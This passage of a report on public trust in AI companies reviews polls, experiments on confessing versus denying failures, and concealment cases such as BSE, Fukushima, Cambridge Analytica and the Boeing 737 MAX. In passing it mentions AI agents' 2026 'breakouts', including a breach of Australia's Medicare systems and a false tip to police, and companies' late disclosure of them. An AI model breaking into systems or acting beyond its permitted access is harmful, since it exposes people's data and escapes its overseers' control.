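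People also use AI for things that seem to require trust. In a March Quinnipiac poll, 21% said they could trust information from AI most or almost all of the time, but 51% had used it to research a topic and 20% for medical advice. People who use AI without trusting it may check its answers, or may find an unreliable answer better than none.

This is partly because people judge AI's effect on themselves separately from its effect on society. In the ABC poll, 57% said AI was bad for society, but 50% said it was good for them personally. Someone who thinks AI will put other people out of work can still find it useful for writing letters.

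O'Neill's warning that behaviour is poor evidence of trust when people have no choice applies to some of this use. Pew found that 60% of adults read the AI summaries in search results, but search engines show those summaries whether or not people want them. Some of the 38% of workers who use chatbots for their jobs may have been told to. Gallup notes that businesses are adding AI to more of their products and workplaces despite low public trust, which will make AI harder to avoid.

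People have more of a say over data centres, because companies need local permission to build them. In the ABC poll, 66% opposed building new ones in the United States and 72% opposed one in their own community. The small gap suggests that most opponents object to new data centres in general, not just to having one nearby. Their reasons could include noise, electricity prices or a wish to slow AI down, so the result doesn't measure distrust of AI companies very well. It does show that the industry has a serious political problem, since local opposition can block construction.

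Whether distrust of AI changes how people vote is less clear. The Pulse of NH, reporting the ABC results in October, called data centres a key issue in the midterms. But 49% of Americans trusted neither party to handle AI, while 26% preferred the Democrats and 19% the Republicans, so a voter angry with AI companies may see little reason to switch parties over AI.

### The four signs of a trust crisis

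By the four signs set out earlier, the surveys show low trust but not yet a trust crisis. Trust hasn't fallen much. Gallup found a four-point drop in a year, and Pew found no drop over two years. The ten-point fall among young adults would be large enough to matter if it spread to other age groups.

Distrust covers the whole AI industry, but it is hard to tell whether it spread from one company to others, because these pollsters asked about AI companies as a group. To find out whether OpenAI's breakouts reduced trust in Google or Anthropic, a pollster would have to ask about each company by name before and after the breakouts.

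Trust in AI companies has clearly stayed low, but most of the distrust existed before the summer of 2026. The incidents or their late disclosure caused a lasting loss of trust only if trust fell afterwards and stayed down, and surveys haven't yet established that it fell.

Of the signs of a trust crisis, changed behaviour comes closest to being present. Customers haven't left, and Navigator found in October that more Americans used AI every week than viewed it favourably. The pressure on AI companies is political, with large majorities supporting compulsory safety standards and opposing new data centres. Such standards and opposition could cost the companies far more than a few cancelled subscriptions, but support for regulation was already strong in May, before the public knew about any of the breakouts.

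## Experiments on disclosure and trust

Unlike pollsters, experimenters can describe the same failure to everyone and randomly vary only how it was revealed or what the culprit said about it. Any difference in trust that is too large to be chance must then come from that change. Such experiments give good evidence that falsely denying a mistake damages trust more than admitting it. They provide much less evidence about delay, because they mostly vary who revealed the failure or how the culprit answered an accusation, rather than how long the culprit waited to disclose the failure.

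### Whether people treat silence as bad news

According to the unravelling argument, sellers disclose everything because buyers assume the worst when sellers stay silent. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a simple game. A sender had private information and could disclose or withhold it. A receiver then had to act on whatever the sender had disclosed.

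Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of withheld information, at least when they didn't get repeated feedback. How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act. Those expectations were right on average, so withholding bad news was a sensible response to a trusting audience.

Unravelling should have been easier in this game than in the AI industry, because receivers knew that the sender had something to disclose. Someone using a chatbot may not know that a test for biological weapons exists, let alone that the developer left it out of the system card. Most Americans tell pollsters that businesses aren't open enough about AI, but this general suspicion is different from thinking less of a company because it left out a particular result.

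The public also gets little feedback that might make it more suspicious, because failures can come to light late or not at all. Australians, for example, waited 97 days to learn of the Medicare breach. The disclosures of 2026 may have taught some people to treat silence as a bad sign. If so, trust in silent companies would fall, and polls might show the start of a trust crisis. But the fall would also give those companies a new reason to disclose.

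### Confessing before someone else tells

Researchers call it "stealing thunder" when a person or company reveals its own failure before anyone else does. Studies in law, marketing and psychology have found that people judge those who do this more kindly than those whose failures are revealed by a third party, according to *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder* (Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues, 2024).

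Their own main experiment involved 201 Canadian undergraduates. The students read about an anti-corruption politician whose team had accepted money from a prohibited donor. One group learned this from an official committee and another from the politician himself. A third group also read why he had decided to confess, a fourth read how his team had discovered the donation, and a fifth got both explanations. In every version he had returned the money. The students then rated his trustworthiness, expertise and credibility on nine-point scales.

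Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues pooled this experiment with five similar ones, including some they might otherwise have left unpublished. Either explanation made the culprit seem more trustworthy and credible, though no more expert. Crisis advisers often avoid giving early details because they may have to correct them later, and OpenAI gave a similar reason for its delay in warning Australia. But a company that doesn't yet know exactly what happened can still say how it found the problem and why it is speaking up.

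But the explanation has to be fairly flattering. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues doubt that a culprit would benefit from admitting that he found the problem by luck or confessed because an employee threatened to expose him. OpenAI found the Medicare breach while investigating another attack, which might not have impressed many people.

The benefit of disclosing bad news first also depends on the company's reputation. In *Softening the blow* (2013), self-disclosure considerably reduced the damage for companies that already had a poor reputation but made no difference for well-regarded ones. Most Americans distrust AI companies, so these companies would probably benefit from disclosing first.

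*Should the shady steal thunder?*, an experiment with 273 Dutch participants, found that a company with a good reputation was more trusted after confessing than one with a bad reputation. A distrusted company can still gain more by confessing than a respected one, even if it ends up less trusted.

Claeys and Cauberghe (2012), in *Crisis response and crisis timing strategies, two sides of the same coin*, found that a company that disclosed a crisis itself could rely on objective information about the crisis, while a company that let someone else disclose it first also needed to add a response, such as an apology. Showing emotion may not help the second kind of company. *Implications of Stealing Thunder* (2013) found that expressing sadness improved a company's reputation only when the company had disclosed the crisis itself. OpenAI published its apology to Australia four days after the prime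 minister had announced the breach, so the apology's tone may have mattered little.

AI companies may also struggle to gain trust by disclosing risks because people suspect their motives. *Weathering the crisis* (2016) found that stealing thunder, or disclosing a problem before others do, worked when participants weren't explicitly aware that the message was meant to persuade them. Readers of AI news are often aware of that intent because critics regularly call the companies' warnings self-serving.

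These studies don't account for how long a company waits before disclosing. They compare companies that speak first with companies that don't, so a company that hides a breach for three months still counts as "stealing thunder" if it announces the breach before anyone else does. Anthropic's disclosure of the false tip to Philadelphia police, 83 days after the event, would also count. The experiments therefore support telling people before a journalist does, but not necessarily telling them soon.

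Each day a company waits to disclose a risk gives someone else another chance to expose it first. Suppose the chance of exposure is 1% a day. The chance that someone else breaks the story is then about 5% (1 − 0.99⁵) if the company waits five days and about 62% (1 − 0.99⁹⁷) if it waits 97. Delay could therefore reduce trust in the company even if people don't care about the delay itself.

### When a mistake starts to look like dishonesty

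In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) tested what happens when someone responds to a competence failure with an integrity failure. Slow monitoring is a competence failure, and lying about what the monitoring found is an integrity failure.

In their first experiment, 200 business students played a manager who was hiring a senior tax accountant. They watched a filmed interview in which the recruiter told the applicant that her former employer's staff had accused her of filing a client's tax return incorrectly. Half the students heard that she hadn't known the tax rules well enough, and half that she had done it on purpose. She then either apologised and took responsibility or denied it and blamed office politics. Afterwards the students rated her integrity and competence and said how likely they were to hire her.

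The second experiment, with 444 students, added a final memo reporting that the state accountancy board had investigated her and found her either guilty or innocent.

*Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007) repeated the first experiment with 102 graduate business students and added a third possible answer. The applicant refused to say whether the accusation was true, saying the matter should stay between her and her former firm. The table shows how the students rated her integrity from 1 to 7. A dash means the experiment didn't include that answer.

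| What she was accused of, and her answer | Accusation unproven (2004) | Accusation unproven (2007) | Later found guilty (2004) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake, apologised | 5.32 | 4.98 | 4.60 |
| Mistake, denied it | 4.27 | 4.21 | 2.62 |
| Mistake, refused to comment | – | 4.17 | – |
| Deliberate, apologised | 2.73 | 2.22 | 2.63 |
| Deliberate, denied it | 4.39 | 4.41 | 2.72 |
| Deliberate, refused to comment | – | 3.57 | – |

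The right-hand column matters most for the argument about concealment. After the board found her guilty, an applicant who had made a mistake and apologised scored 4.60. One who had made the same mistake and denied it scored 2.62, no better than an applicant who had falsified the return on purpose. The false denial turned a failure of competence into one of integrity and lowered her score by about two points, or one and a half times the typical spread in individual ratings, a very large effect for a psychology experiment.

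People find integrity failures harder to forgive than incompetence because they draw a stronger conclusion from a single dishonest act than from a single error. They believe that a skilled person sometimes performs badly, so one error doesn't prove incompetence. But they believe that an honest person never cheats, so they take one dishonest act as proof of dishonesty. Later good behaviour proves little to them, because dishonest people also behave well when it suits them.

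In the earlier example, one late disclosure lowered the observer's confidence that a firm was candid from 80% to 36%. If she had believed that candid firms are never late, the same disclosure would have lowered her confidence to zero, and no number of timely disclosures could have raised it again. The damage from a delay therefore depends heavily on whether people think an honest company might also be late.

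OpenAI was slow to report the Medicare breach but didn't deny it, so the experiment doesn't show that people would treat its conduct as a lie. Unnamed OpenAI employees claim that executives pressured them to keep quiet about the German wiki. That claim could be more damaging, because it gives people a reason to think the silence was deliberate.

Refusing to comment is closer to what companies often do. After a mistake, it did no better than denial and worse than an apology, scoring 4.17 against 4.98 for the apology. Each group in this experiment had only 16 to 18 people, so the true gap between refusing to comment and apologizing could plausibly be anywhere between almost zero and 1.6 points. But a second experiment by Ferrin and colleagues, in another setting and with participants from another country, also supported their conclusion that silence is a poor response.

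They explain this with research on how people form beliefs. People tend to believe an accusation as soon as they understand it, and to reject it only afterwards, if they have the time and motivation. An accused person who says nothing leaves the belief in place. This may also help explain why it is better to confess first, since people then start out believing the culprit's own version.

### When honesty costs trust

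The same experiments show that an honest answer can lower trust. When applicants were accused of unproven deliberate wrongdoing, the one who admitted it scored 2.73 for integrity and the one who denied it scored 4.39. In another comparison, refusing to comment scored higher than admitting it, at 3.57 against 2.22.

Lying about cheating brought almost no extra penalty, even when the lie was found out. A proven cheat who had denied everything scored 2.72 for integrity, compared with 2.63 for one who had confessed. Kim and colleagues call it irrational to reward false denials in this way and suggest that managers create stronger incentives for honesty.

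The students did punish the lie when they decided whether to hire her. On a seven-point scale of willingness to hire, the proven cheat scored 4.07 if she had confessed and 2.82 if she had lied. While the accusation remained unproven, lying scored higher, at 4.45 against 3.57. Lying therefore gains 0.88 points if the accusation is never proven and loses 1.25 if it is. This crude combination of the two experiments implies that a guilty applicant who cares only about being hired should lie unless the chance of proof is above 0.88 ÷ (0.88 + 1.25), or about 41%.

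When the applicant had only made a mistake, apologising made the students more willing to hire her than denial did, both while the accusation was unproven (4.56 against 4.22) and after the board had found her guilty (4.21 against 2.85). It also raised their ratings of her integrity in both cases.

If companies face similar incentives, voluntary disclosure will tend to reveal honest mistakes and leave deliberate misconduct hidden, though the misconduct is what regulators most need to know about. A developer whose monitoring missed a breach has good reason to admit it if asked, but one whose executives knowingly ignored a warning may do better to deny it, unless an auditor or a court is fairly likely to find emails that show what they knew. This is a further argument for making disclosure compulsory and giving outsiders access to company records.

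The second experiment also bears on companies' main excuse for waiting, that they wanted to be sure of the facts. Some applicants apologised and then turned out to be innocent. When they had been accused of a mistake, the premature apology did them almost no harm. They scored 5.34 for integrity, compared with 5.07 for innocent applicants who had denied the accusation, and were about as likely to be hired. When they had been accused of deliberate wrongdoing, apologising reduced their integrity score from 5.30 to 3.39. A developer that says early that its monitoring may have failed is therefore taking a small risk, so long as it doesn't also confess to bad intentions.

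### From the classroom to a public controversy

Most participants in the experiments described in detail here were students, and all of them judged one person they had never heard of. A large AI company is different because many people already use its products and have opinions about its founder. It can also respond in ways that a job applicant can't, such as dismissing an executive or setting up an oversight board. Kim and colleagues say these responses still need testing.

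AI companies also start with much less trust than the accountant, whose integrity a separate group of students rated above 5 out of 7 before any accusation. A false denial might therefore lower trust in them by fewer points than it did for her, although the research on companies with poor reputations suggests that they would gain more from confessing first.

The students gave their ratings immediately after watching the interview, whereas in a real controversy people hear about an incident over weeks, forget some of it, and hear about the next one. A single rating can't show whether lost trust returns after three months, or whether a fourth late disclosure does more damage than the first. Kim and colleagues expect their results to apply to longer relationships, but they cite an earlier experiment in which admitting fault restored cooperation better after short interactions and denial did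 so better after long ones.

Experiments may also exaggerate how much the manner of a disclosure affects the general public, because participants have to pay attention. Even then, they miss things. In Kim and colleagues' second experiment, only 74% could correctly answer four simple questions about what they had just seen. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues asked their students to rate, from 1 to 9, how true it was that someone other than the politician had revealed his wrongdoing. Those who had read the committee's announcement averaged 6.75, but those who had read his own basic confession averaged 5.35, slightly above the middle of the scale. If students who have just read a confession are unsure who made it, people who glance at a headline about Medicare will often not know whether OpenAI or the prime minister announced the breach, or how long either had known.

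The experiments also leave out successful concealment. Every student heard the accusation, whereas a company that hides a failure usually hopes the public never will. The experiments can therefore show how to respond once someone asks, but not that a company is worse off keeping a failure secret.

The results are most useful for showing the direction of an effect. The effect on the accountant was large and has a plausible explanation, so people would probably also punish an AI company for a proven lie about an incident. The two-point drop is not a reliable forecast of opinion poll results.

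### An experiment on AI disclosure

There seems to be no published experiment that tests whether trust in an AI developer depends on how soon it disclosed an incident, or on whether an outside auditor had checked its safety claims. An experiment on timing wouldn't be hard to run.

A representative sample of adults could read about an AI agent that broke into a government website holding aggregate statistics. In each version the developer would discover the breach on the day it happened. Researchers would assign people at random to five groups:

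- The first reads an article about the company that doesn't mention a breach.
- The second reads that the company announced the breach after five days.
- The third reads that a journalist revealed it after five days.
- The fourth reads that the company announced it after 97 days.
- The fifth reads that a journalist revealed it after 97 days.

Comparing the first two groups would measure the damage from a promptly disclosed incident. Comparing the second and fourth would measure the damage from the delay, with the company breaking the news in both. Comparing the fourth and fifth would show how much worse it is for a company to be exposed after a long silence than to come forward itself.

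The experiment would need to be much larger than the ones with accountants. Suppose the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level. If people rate their trust from 0 to 100 and the standard deviation is 25, that is a difference of five points. Each group then needs

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² = 392 people,

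or almost 2,000 in total. Testing whether delay does more harm when a journalist reveals it would take about twice as many people in each group, because that test compares two differences, each with its own sampling error.

The researchers should also ask about trust in the company's rivals, to see whether distrust spreads, and survey everyone again three months later, to see whether it lasts. They could let participants choose which company's chatbot to use for a paid task, to see whether their behaviour changes too. To test whether people forgive a slow company more readily than a secretive one, a second version could tell some participants that the delay happened because the company was still investigating, and others that it happened because executives had told staff to keep quiet.

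A third version could keep the timing the same and vary who had checked the company's account: nobody, an evaluator that depends on the company for access, or an auditor with full access to its records. Many people might not notice the difference between the last two.

Researchers would also have to choose between an invented company and a real one. An invented company makes the comparison cleaner, but participants would have no existing opinion of it, and existing opinions seem to matter a great deal. A story about OpenAI or Google would be more realistic, but the researchers would have to tell participants at the end that the breach was fictional, after asking the follow-up questions about trust.

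## Trust crises in other industries after risks were concealed

Researchers can't create a trust crisis in a laboratory, but they can study those in other industries. British officials played down the danger of mad cow disease, a Japanese electricity company withheld a warning about tsunamis, Facebook didn't tell users that a political consultancy had obtained their data, and Boeing didn't tell pilots about software that could push their plane's nose down. Trust fell substantially each time. The secrecy probably made people angrier, but researchers can seldom measure its effect separately from that of the danger, because people mostly learned of both at once.

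### Mad cow disease in Britain

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, is a fatal brain disease of cattle. British vets identified it in 1986, after farmers had for decades fed cattle the processed remains of other animals. The Independent's *Public misled over BSE* reports that Lord Phillips, the judge who chaired the public inquiry, found no cover-up but found an "embargo" on passing on information in the first six months. An MP said in a debate recorded in Hansard (2001) that ministers knew by 24 February 1988 that civil servants were worried about a possible danger to people.

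The government took precautions in case BSE could infect humans but kept telling the public that beef was safe. On 20 March 1996, the health secretary announced that BSE had probably caused a new fatal brain disease in people. By 2000, more than 80 people, most of them young, had died of it or were dying.

The BSE Inquiry's *Findings and Conclusions* (2000) concludes that British ministers did not lie about BSE. They believed the risk to humans was remote and were preoccupied with preventing an alarmist reaction. They also didn't hide the growing evidence that BSE was unlike scrapie, the sheep disease they had compared it to. But they never told the public that infection in humans had come to look more likely, and some of their statements didn't mention that beef was safe only if the industry followed the precautions. The inquiry considered the resulting impression that people couldn't catch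 the disease a significant factor in the public's feeling of betrayal.

People who had spent more than two years on the evidence reached that judgement, but they didn't measure the betrayal. Smith came closer to measuring it. He happened to be surveying meat eaters in central Scotland when the news broke, and within three days he had traced and requestioned 50 people from his original sample. Smith's *How now, mad-cow?* suggests that the scare had reduced their trust in sources of information. Fifty people are too few to show by how much, and the second survey came too early to show whether the loss lasted.

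Beef sales fell sharply, though the size of the fall depends on the measure. Bentley's *Beefy sales let meat industry off the hook* reports that Tesco's sales of fresh beef dropped by more than half. Figures in Hansard (1996) show that households bought 19% less beef by weight in the four weeks to 22 September than in the four weeks to 10 March, though some of that drop may have been seasonal. A study for the government put the fall in demand for British beef and beef products at 36%, and the net cost to the economy at £740 million to £980 million in the first year. Farmers Weekly's *BSE crisis cost 1bn in first year* adds that no more than 1,000 people lost their jobs, though some had predicted that 46,000 would.

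Tesco's beef sales were back to normal by November 1996, less than three weeks after scientists published the strongest evidence yet that BSE was killing people. Supermarkets had cut prices drastically, which must have helped. By 2000 the National Farmers' Union was claiming in a statement published by Just Food that people ate more beef than before the crisis. The union had an interest in saying so, and a pilot study summarised in Faunalytics' *Influences On Behaviour Towards Food-Related Health Risks* found overall consumption still somewhat lower. More than a third of the study's participants had temporarily given up British beef.

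Trust in what the government said seems to have taken much longer to recover. Almost three years after the announcement, most people still didn't trust the government to tell the truth about food safety, yet 86% had confidence in the food they ate, according to a poll in Farmers Weekly's *Government not trusted on food safety* (1999). Fear of the disease, which should have kept people away from beef, had mostly faded, but people still doubted officials, as they would if they felt misled. Without a matching poll from before 1996, though, nobody can tell how much of that doubt existed before the crisis.

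Food Safety News' *Food safety less of a concern in UK now than decade ago* (2012) reported that BSE had fallen to the bottom of the list of food concerns in a survey by Britain's Food Standards Agency. This shows that people had stopped worrying about the disease, but not that they would believe the next minister who told them something was safe.

### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. Engineers at the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the plant, had calculated in 2008 that a wave of more than 15 metres could hit the site. The plant had defences against a wave of about 6 metres. TEPCO gave the regulator the 2008 figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster.

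In 2012, an independent commission set up by Japan's parliament, known as NAIIC, called the Fukushima nuclear accident "profoundly manmade". It rejected TEPCO's claim that nobody could have foreseen the tsunami, and found that the company's managers and the regulators had "deliberately postponed" safety decisions, according to Common Dreams' *Fukushima Nuclear Disaster 'Clearly Man-Made', says Parliamentary Panel* (2012). An extract in beSpacific's *Report* shows that the commission blamed collusion between TEPCO, the regulators and the government rather than any individual's incompetence. In psychologists' terms, this was closer to an integrity failure than a competence failure.

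TEPCO also didn't confirm the meltdowns until May 2011, two months after they happened. In 2016 it admitted that its president during the accident had told staff not to use the word "meltdown".

In April 2011, a month after the Fukushima accident, 44% of Japanese adults told the Pew Research Center that they wanted their country to rely less on nuclear power. A year later, 70% did. The shock of the accident can't easily explain the rise, because Pew's first survey also came after the accident. Admissions about the meltdowns might explain it, but people also spent that year hearing about contaminated food and evacuees who couldn't go home. The rise is therefore only weak evidence that secrecy turned people against nuclear power.

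By May 2012 Japan had no reactor running. Public support for restarting reactors took more than a decade to return. In the Asahi newspaper's polls, supporters first outnumbered opponents in February 2023, when the war in Ukraine had made imported fuel expensive. People may have wanted cheaper electricity without trusting TEPCO any more than before.

The loss of trust also spread to other countries. IPS Journal notes that public opposition after Fukushima led the German government to close all of the country's nuclear plants. TEPCO ran none of them, and many Germans had opposed nuclear power for decades. Germany therefore shows that an accident can increase distrust abroad, but it is weak evidence about the effects of concealment. Japan meets all four tests of a trust crisis: the loss of trust was large, affected every nuclear operator, lasted for years, and changed what people and governments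 did.

### Facebook and Cambridge Analytica

The Facebook case is closer to the AI incidents of 2026, because the harm to any one person was small or hard to see. In 2014 a Cambridge researcher used a personality quiz to collect data from about 270,000 Facebook users and from their friends, who were not asked. He passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people were affected.

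Facebook learned by December 2015 that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data, when The Guardian reported that Ted Cruz's presidential campaign was using it. Facebook told the consultancy to delete the data but didn't tell the users. In March 2018 Christopher Wylie, a former Cambridge Analytica employee, gave journalists a much fuller account, and Facebook notified the affected users the next month. America's financial regulator later alleged that for more than two years Facebook had told investors its users' data might be misused, when it knew this had already happened. In 2019 Facebook paid $100 million to settle that case, without admitting the allegation, and $5 billion to settle a separate privacy case.

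The share of American Facebook users who thought the company was committed to protecting their data fell from 79% in 2017 to 28% in April 2018, according to the Ponemon Institute, which studies privacy. Users' behaviour changed much less. In a Pew survey that summer, 26% of American users said they had deleted the app from their phones in the past year. Yet 69% of American adults used Facebook in 2019, about the same as the 68% in early 2018, and daily users worldwide kept rising, from 1.40 billion at the end of 2017 to 1.47 billion by June 2018.

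Trust in Facebook hadn't clearly recovered from the Cambridge Analytica scandal by late 2021, when 72% of American internet users in a Washington Post poll said they trusted the company little or not at all with their data. Other scandals had followed by then, so the distrust can't all be due to Cambridge Analytica.

News that Cambridge Analytica held Facebook users' data came out in December 2015 and again in 2018, but only the second round of reports caused a crisis. By then Facebook had kept quiet for more than two years. The number of people known to be affected was also far larger, a named insider was talking, and Donald Trump had won an election with Cambridge Analytica working for his campaign. The delay was one of several reasons for people to be angrier in 2018, and the polls can't show which mattered most.

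### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's secrecy was more serious because pilots needed the missing information to fly safely. The 737 MAX's new software, MCAS, could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilot. It relied on a single sensor, so a fault in that sensor could trigger it.

After an 18-month investigation, the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure described a "culture of concealment" at Boeing in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Boeing didn't tell pilots that the MCAS software existed. When the software activated in a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing didn't share the simulator result, and no rule required it to.

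An alert for disagreement between the plane's two sensors also did not work on about 80% of the fleet, Business Jet Traveler notes, and Boeing kept delivering planes after it learned of the fault. Money was a likely motive for keeping quiet. Boeing's contract with Southwest Airlines required it to cut the price of each plane by at least $1 million if the regulator required simulator training, according to AirInsight.

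On 28 October 2018, MCAS activated by mistake on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem, and the crew cut power to the part of the tail that the software was moving. The captain didn't report this step. The next day, the same plane crashed with a different crew, killing all 189 people on board. About two weeks later, Boeing told airlines about MCAS. Pilots were furious, but the planes kept flying. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157.

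In the Boeing 737 MAX case, the concealment and the harm can't be separated even in principle, because pilots who knew about MCAS would have had a better chance of surviving. The months between the two crashes are more informative. By mid-November 2018, after the first crash, regulators and airlines knew that Boeing had kept MCAS from pilots, but no major regulator grounded the aircraft until a second crash killed another 157 people. China, the European Union and Canada then grounded it within days, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) followed on 13 March 2019.

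The order in which countries acted shows that distrust had spread from Boeing to the FAA, whose judgement other regulators had usually followed. They had reason to doubt it, because the FAA let Boeing employees check parts of the design on its behalf. A report by the House committee's Democratic staff cites a draft FAA staff survey in which 43% of respondents said the agency delegated too much of this work to industry.

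The FAA let the Boeing 737 MAX fly again in November 2020, after grounding it for 20 months. It is harder to tell when travellers trusted Boeing again, because they couldn't book seats on the plane while it was grounded, and the Covid-19 pandemic had sharply reduced air travel by the time it returned. Boeing's commercial aircraft deliveries fell from 806 in 2018 to 380 in 2019, but mostly because airlines couldn't accept planes they weren't allowed to fly.

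### Genetically modified food

Trust can also fall when nobody has hidden a harm. Genetically modified (GM) soya from the United States began reaching European shops in late 1996, a few months after the BSE announcement. In the European Commission's Eurobarometer surveys, the share of Europeans with confidence in the companies, universities and governments responsible for biotechnology fell from 40% in 1996 to 34% in 1999. The European Union approved no new GM crops from 1998 to 2004.

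Widespread public distrust can arise without a concealed danger. In a British poll in February 1999, 57% of people were concerned about the production of GM food and 54% about BSE, although no study had shown that GM food had harmed any consumer and BSE had killed dozens of people in Britain alone.

However, American exporters mixed GM soya with ordinary soya without labelling it, so shoppers who wanted to avoid it couldn't. They could fairly complain that companies had kept something from them, even if it was harmless. Many had also just seen ministers admit that beef might kill them, and may therefore have doubted the next food that experts called safe. By 2002 the Eurobarometer figure had risen to 50%, well above its 1996 level, but the halt on approvals continued. A government may therefore keep restricting a technology after trust has recovered.

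The apparent fall in Americans' trust in GM food may be mostly due to a change in the survey question. According to IPS Journal, 37% of Americans believed GM food was safe in 2014 and 27% did in 2020, although 88% of the scientists in one survey thought it was. But Pew's 2020 survey let people answer that they didn't know enough to judge, and about a third did. The share who called GM food unsafe was also lower than in 2014.

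### The Tylenol poisonings

Companies arguing for candour often cite Tylenol. In autumn 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking Tylenol capsules that somebody had laced with cyanide. Johnson & Johnson, whose subsidiary made the drug, warned the public, recalled about 31 million bottles at a cost of around $100 million, and brought the product back within weeks in packaging that showed if anyone had opened it. Tylenol's share of the American market for non-prescription painkillers fell from about 35% to less than 10%, but recovered to around 30% within a year.

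Candour was only one of several possible reasons for the recovery. The company was a victim of the crime, and the new seals dealt directly with the danger. The company also started with an excellent reputation, which most AI companies lack.

Johnson & Johnson had little chance to hide the danger, because local officials had found the cyanide and warned the public before the company could have done so. It chose an expensive recall. The case is therefore better evidence for acting quickly on a known danger than for disclosing a secret one. The company's correction of a false statement is more relevant to disclosure. It first told reporters that it kept no cyanide where it made the drug, then corrected itself after learning that a laboratory there used some for testing. The correction did no visible lasting damage, which fits the experimental finding that people forgive an honest mistake.

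### How far AI resembles these cases

AI has most in common with aviation. In both, a few companies make the product, outsiders can't judge its safety themselves, and the people who know most about its dangers work for the companies that sell it. Boeing employees checked Boeing's designs for the FAA, and AI developers test their own models, usually with no agency that could overrule the result. Japan had a regulator, but the commission concluded that the company it regulated had captured it, according to the summary reported in Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*.

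Regulators captured by an industry tend to lose public trust along with it, and honest regulators can too if they reassure people too confidently. The BSE Inquiry found that the agriculture ministry had not set out to favour farmers over consumers, but the public still felt betrayed. Governments that receive private reports about AI incidents run the same risk.

The largest difference is that no single AI incident has killed many people. IPS Journal notes that parents are suing AI companies over their children's deaths, but these deaths happened separately, and a court must decide in each case what the chatbot contributed. The breakouts of 2026 mostly exposed data or disrupted websites. Judging by Facebook, that kind of harm can destroy a great deal of trust without driving users away. By contrast, the crises that closed power stations or grounded aircraft all began with a physical disaster.

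AI developers also talk about danger differently from how the British government did in the 1990s. Ministers insisted that beef was safe, so the March 1996 announcement contradicted years of reassurance. Some AI companies say openly that their technology could kill everyone. People who have heard that warning will be less surprised by bad news and perhaps less likely to feel deceived.

But a general warning doesn't protect a company that gives a specific reassurance and fails to update it. The BSE Inquiry complained that officials' view of the risk had changed and the public wasn't told. OpenAI did something similar on a smaller scale in 2026, when it learned of the Medicare breach and didn't promptly update its reassuring July statement. That statement may well have remained true, but ministers' statements about beef were also often defensible when read closely.

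### The cases that nobody studied

All four histories of concealment are famous because they ended badly. Governments don't hold two-year inquiries into risks that stayed hidden or that drew little public interest when they came to light. Suppose 200 companies hide a serious risk, 20 are found out, and 4 of those suffer a trust crisis. Someone who studied only those four would find concealment in every case and might conclude that it leads to disaster, even though 98% of the companies avoided a crisis.

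Nobody knows how often companies are exposed for concealing risks without an immediate crisis, but the well-known histories include some examples. The press exposed the misuse of Facebook data in 2015, and users barely reacted. Boeing's silence about MCAS was known for four months before regulators grounded the plane. In 2002 TEPCO admitted that it had falsified safety inspection records for years. Its president resigned and it temporarily shut all 17 of its reactors for checks, but Japan kept its nuclear industry, and TEPCO was still running Fukushima Daiichi nine years later. Historians remember these earlier exposures mainly because something worse followed. There must be others that led to nothing, at companies that never became known for a scandal.

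## How disclosure rules have worked in other industries

Studying disclosure rules avoids the bias of looking only at famous cover-ups, because a rule covers every restaurant, factory or hospital in a place, including those with nothing to hide. Researchers can compare places that have a rule with places that don't. Their studies suggest that disclosure rules often change how companies behave, but the evidence that the rules make people safer is mixed, and almost no researchers have measured whether they make people trust companies more.

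### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Los Angeles County inspectors had been scoring restaurants for years, but customers had rarely seen the results. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to require restaurants to display the grade from their latest hygiene inspection in the window, and the rule took effect on 16 January 1998.

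In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie studied 13,544 restaurants in Los Angeles County from 1996 to 1998, before and after the county introduced hygiene grade cards. They estimated that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. A restaurant's revenue didn't depend on its hygiene score before the cards, but afterwards an A brought in about 5% more revenue than a B.

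Some of the rise in scores came from lenient inspectors. A restaurant needed 90 points for an A, and after the grade cards were introduced, a suspiciously large number scored exactly 90. Jin and Leslie thought inspectors were probably overlooking a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short.

To find out whether the food had become safer, Jin and Leslie compared hospital admissions for illnesses that nearly always come from food with admissions for other digestive illnesses, in Los Angeles and in the rest of California, before and after the rule. In 1998, food-related admissions fell by 13% in Los Angeles and rose by 3% elsewhere. After adjusting for other differences, they concluded that compulsory cards had reduced food-related admissions by about 20%.

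That figure became very influential. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted restaurant grading after the study came out. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators cited the fall in illness in 61% of the policy debates it identified. Ho and his co-authors had planned to build on the result with their own experiment in Seattle, but the effect disappeared when they collected more years of data.

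They attributed the fall in admissions to the fading of a salmonella outbreak. The outbreak, one of the largest in California's history, struck the south of the state in the mid-1990s, apparently because of contamination at a single large egg ranch. Salmonella caused 61% of the food-related admissions in Jin and Leslie's data. As the outbreak faded, admissions fell across southern California, including in counties that hadn't changed their grading rules. In 1998 the rate of reported salmonella cases fell by 20% in Los Angeles and by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which had no restaurant grades.

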